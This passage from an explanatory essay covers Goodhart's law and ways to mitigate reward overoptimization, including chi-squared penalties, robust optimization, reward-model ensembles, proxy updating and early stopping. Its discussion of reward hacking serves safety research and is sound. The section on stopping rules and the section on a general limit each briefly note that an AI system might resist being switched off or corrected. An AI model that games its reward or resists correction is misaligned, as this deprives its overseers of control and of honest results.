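One remedy is to cap the scores, since a bounded error can't have a heavy tail. But this can introduce a new mistake if real gains and losses are sometimes huge. A trading system with capped rewards, for instance, would score a large loss the same as a ruinous one if both were beyond the cap.

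#### A stricter measure of distance

Another remedy is to measure the departure differently. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies planning systems that optimize learned rewards, cites work by Huang and colleagues showing that a chi-squared penalty gives guarantees that a Kullback–Leibler penalty can't. If *P*(*a*) is the new probability of action *a*, the chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ (*P*(*a*) − *p*(*a*))²/*p*(*a*).

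Because χ² divides by the baseline probability, it becomes very large when a system does something rare much more often than the baseline does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the errors in the baseline. In the heavy-tailed example, σ is about 0.87, so a system can't gain 150 from errors unless χ² is at least 30,000. The three strategies in the table have a χ² of 100 million or more, and χ² rises as the system exploits rarer errors. The guarantee requires a finite σ, and the developer needs some idea of how large σ is.

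### Planning for the worst case

A developer who knows roughly how wrong a proxy is can consider every value function that could be the true one, given that knowledge, and choose the behaviour with the highest worst-case value across them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does this for a proxy whose correlation with true reward is known under a baseline policy. It proves that the method maximizes a lower bound on the true improvement over that baseline.

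In the teaching example, suppose the authority knows that its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true value across existing schools, and knows the average and standard deviation of true value there. If every school followed plan A, the true value would be at least 0.85. If every school drilled, it could be as low as 0.40, because so few schools drill now that the correlation puts little limit on how bad drilling could be. The cautious choice is therefore plan A, even though drilling has the higher score. If the correlation were below about 0.31, even plan A could be worse than the present mix.

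The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought a similar method, robust control, from engineering into economics. A central bank using it starts with one model of the economy and considers alternatives that past data could hardly distinguish from it. The bank then picks the policy that does best under the worst of these. Hansen and Sargent mainly worried about errors in how the economy is modeled, but the method can also allow for errors about what people want. In both cases someone must decide how many alternatives to consider, because too few may leave out the truth and too many make almost any change look dangerous.

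Developers can also build caution into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adjusts a reward model so that it gives low scores to answers it might otherwise overrate. Language models optimized against this pessimistic model did well without any penalty for moving away from the baseline. Some of the models that did well had moved so far that a Kullback–Leibler penalty would have excluded them. Distance from the baseline is therefore an imperfect sign of danger, and penalizing it excludes some good behaviour.

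### Optimizing against several models

*Goodhart in the Planner* lists ensembles, groups of reward models used together, among the methods that reduce overoptimization. A developer can maximize the models' average score or the lowest score any of them gives.

Averaging models works well against many small, independent errors. Suppose each model's error has two parts, one shared by all the models and one independent, and each part has a standard deviation of 1. A single model's total error then has a standard deviation of 1.41. Averaging four models reduces it to 1.12, but adding more can never bring it below 1.

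Using the lowest score protects better against one very large error than using the average. If one of five models overrates a bad answer by 100 points, the average rises by 20, while the lowest score doesn't change. But one model that badly underrates a good answer can cause it to be rejected.

With the authority's budget of 10 million, the value models 2*x* + *y* and *x* + 2*y* are each highest when all the money goes to a different good. The average of their scores is the same for every split. The lower of the two scores is highest when the authority spends 5 million each on teaching and books, which is also the best budget if the two are useful only in combination. But if 2*x* + *y* is correct, the even split has a true value of 15, while the best budget has a value of 20.

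Ensembles depend on the models' errors being independent, as does the defence of robustness analysis by Kuorikoski and colleagues. This condition is harder to meet under optimization. An optimizer searches millions of cases for one where the models agree, which a scientist comparing models doesn't usually do. If the models share a mistake, the optimizer will tend to find the options where they all make it. Neth adds that even a set of proxies can miss features that nobody can measure.

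### Changing the proxy as features become scarce

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing an incomplete proxy pushes the omitted features to their minimum. They also proposed a way to avoid this by changing the proxy during optimization. As Neth explains their method, they calculate each feature's sensitivity, which is how much true value changes when the feature receives slightly more resources. They then build a proxy from the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, hold the others constant, and repeat as the sensitivities change.

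In the website example, suppose the site starts with little revenue and engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. Extra resources then help revenue and engagement most, and diversity and well-being least.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After optimizing revenue and diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
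| After optimizing engagement and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The method reaches the best possible state in two rounds, whereas optimizing a fixed proxy of revenue and engagement would have ended at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the method always converges to the best state if their Compactness condition holds.

Neth objects that if designers knew enough to use this method, it isn't clear why they would need a proxy. They would have to hold well-being constant in the first round and measure it in the second, though they left it out because it is extremely hard to measure. They would also have to know how each feature affects true value. Neth also considers the proof's Compactness assumption too strong.

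He still accepts that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent failure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests a less demanding version, in which an AI system keeps learning what its designers want after it starts work. The designers can comment on its actions, and it can ask them about outcomes it is unsure of. The paper leaves open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

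### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also considers a simpler strategy he calls "chill optimization". People optimize the best proxy they have, stop if true value starts to fall, and try to build a better proxy before continuing. They only have to know whether true value is going up or down, not measure every feature or know how much true value has changed. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues works without knowing the direction of change, but it requires a limit on how far the proxy can be from true value.

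The strategy may stop well short of the best outcome, and if true value falls from the start, people end up slightly worse off than before. Neth mainly objects that people often can't tell whether true value is rising or falling. Some of the harm may affect features they can't measure, or may appear only later. In Texas, Deming and colleagues found that part of the harm from school ratings showed up in former pupils' earnings at age 25, about ten years after the tenth-grade exams. An authority that waited for this evidence would have put many more year groups through the same policy.

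Even when people notice a decline, they may not know its cause. A natural disaster can lower true value while optimizing the proxy is still helping, and good luck can hide the damage that optimizing it does. People may also have legal or institutional reasons to keep optimizing. An AI system might resist being switched off, though Neth thinks preventing this is arguably easier than building the right proxy for every situation.

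### Arguments for a general limit

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimization in advance instead of waiting for signs of trouble. No training objective fully captures what its developers want, and training never satisfies the objective perfectly. Whether strong optimization then does harm depends on how the remaining errors are distributed, which developers can't work out without a mathematical description of their true goal. They can't tell beforehand when further optimization will become harmful, and a capable system might resist correction after that point, so the paper recommends stopping early enough to leave a safety margin. Developers could also restrict the model's size so that it can't optimize further.

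The argument is a reason for developers to be cautious, but they can't use it to work out where to stop. Unless they can locate the point where further optimization becomes harmful, they can't know whether a particular safety margin is large enough. Maier and colleagues also call harmful overoptimization a "plausible default", which is weaker than a proof that it will happen.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports limiting optimization by estimating how much information a safe objective would need. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, describing one safe outcome might take terabytes. Most outcomes are unreachable in practice, so the designers might have to describe millions or billions of them to include one the system could achieve. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The paper also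 analyses a version in which similar outcomes have the same value, and argues that a safe objective would probably still need too much information. People's values may have more regularity than either version allows, which would make a safe objective easier to describe.

The same paper proves that even a crude proxy can help if the optimizer is limited enough, a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law", but this proof doesn't identify the right limit either. The paper acknowledges that limiting a system's abilities also reduces the good it can do, and calls for methods that lower the risk without this drawback.

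Limiting optimization sacrifices much more value in some cases than in others. Keeping a fish stock at 60% of carrying capacity reduces the catch by only 4% from its maximum, while in the timetable example, the stopping rule left one school with half the value it could have had. In medicine, a system that stayed close to what doctors already do would be less likely to recommend a dangerous treatment, but also less likely to discover a much better one.

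Competition makes a limit harder to keep. Maier and colleagues note that AI companies are pursuing more autonomous systems for their economic, scientific and military potential. A company that stops early suffers all the harm from its lower scores, while others get much of the benefit of avoiding a disaster. If customers choose systems by their scores, they may move to a company that kept optimizing. Limits have failed in fisheries too, as when the Peruvian anchovy fleet caught far more than scientists had advised.
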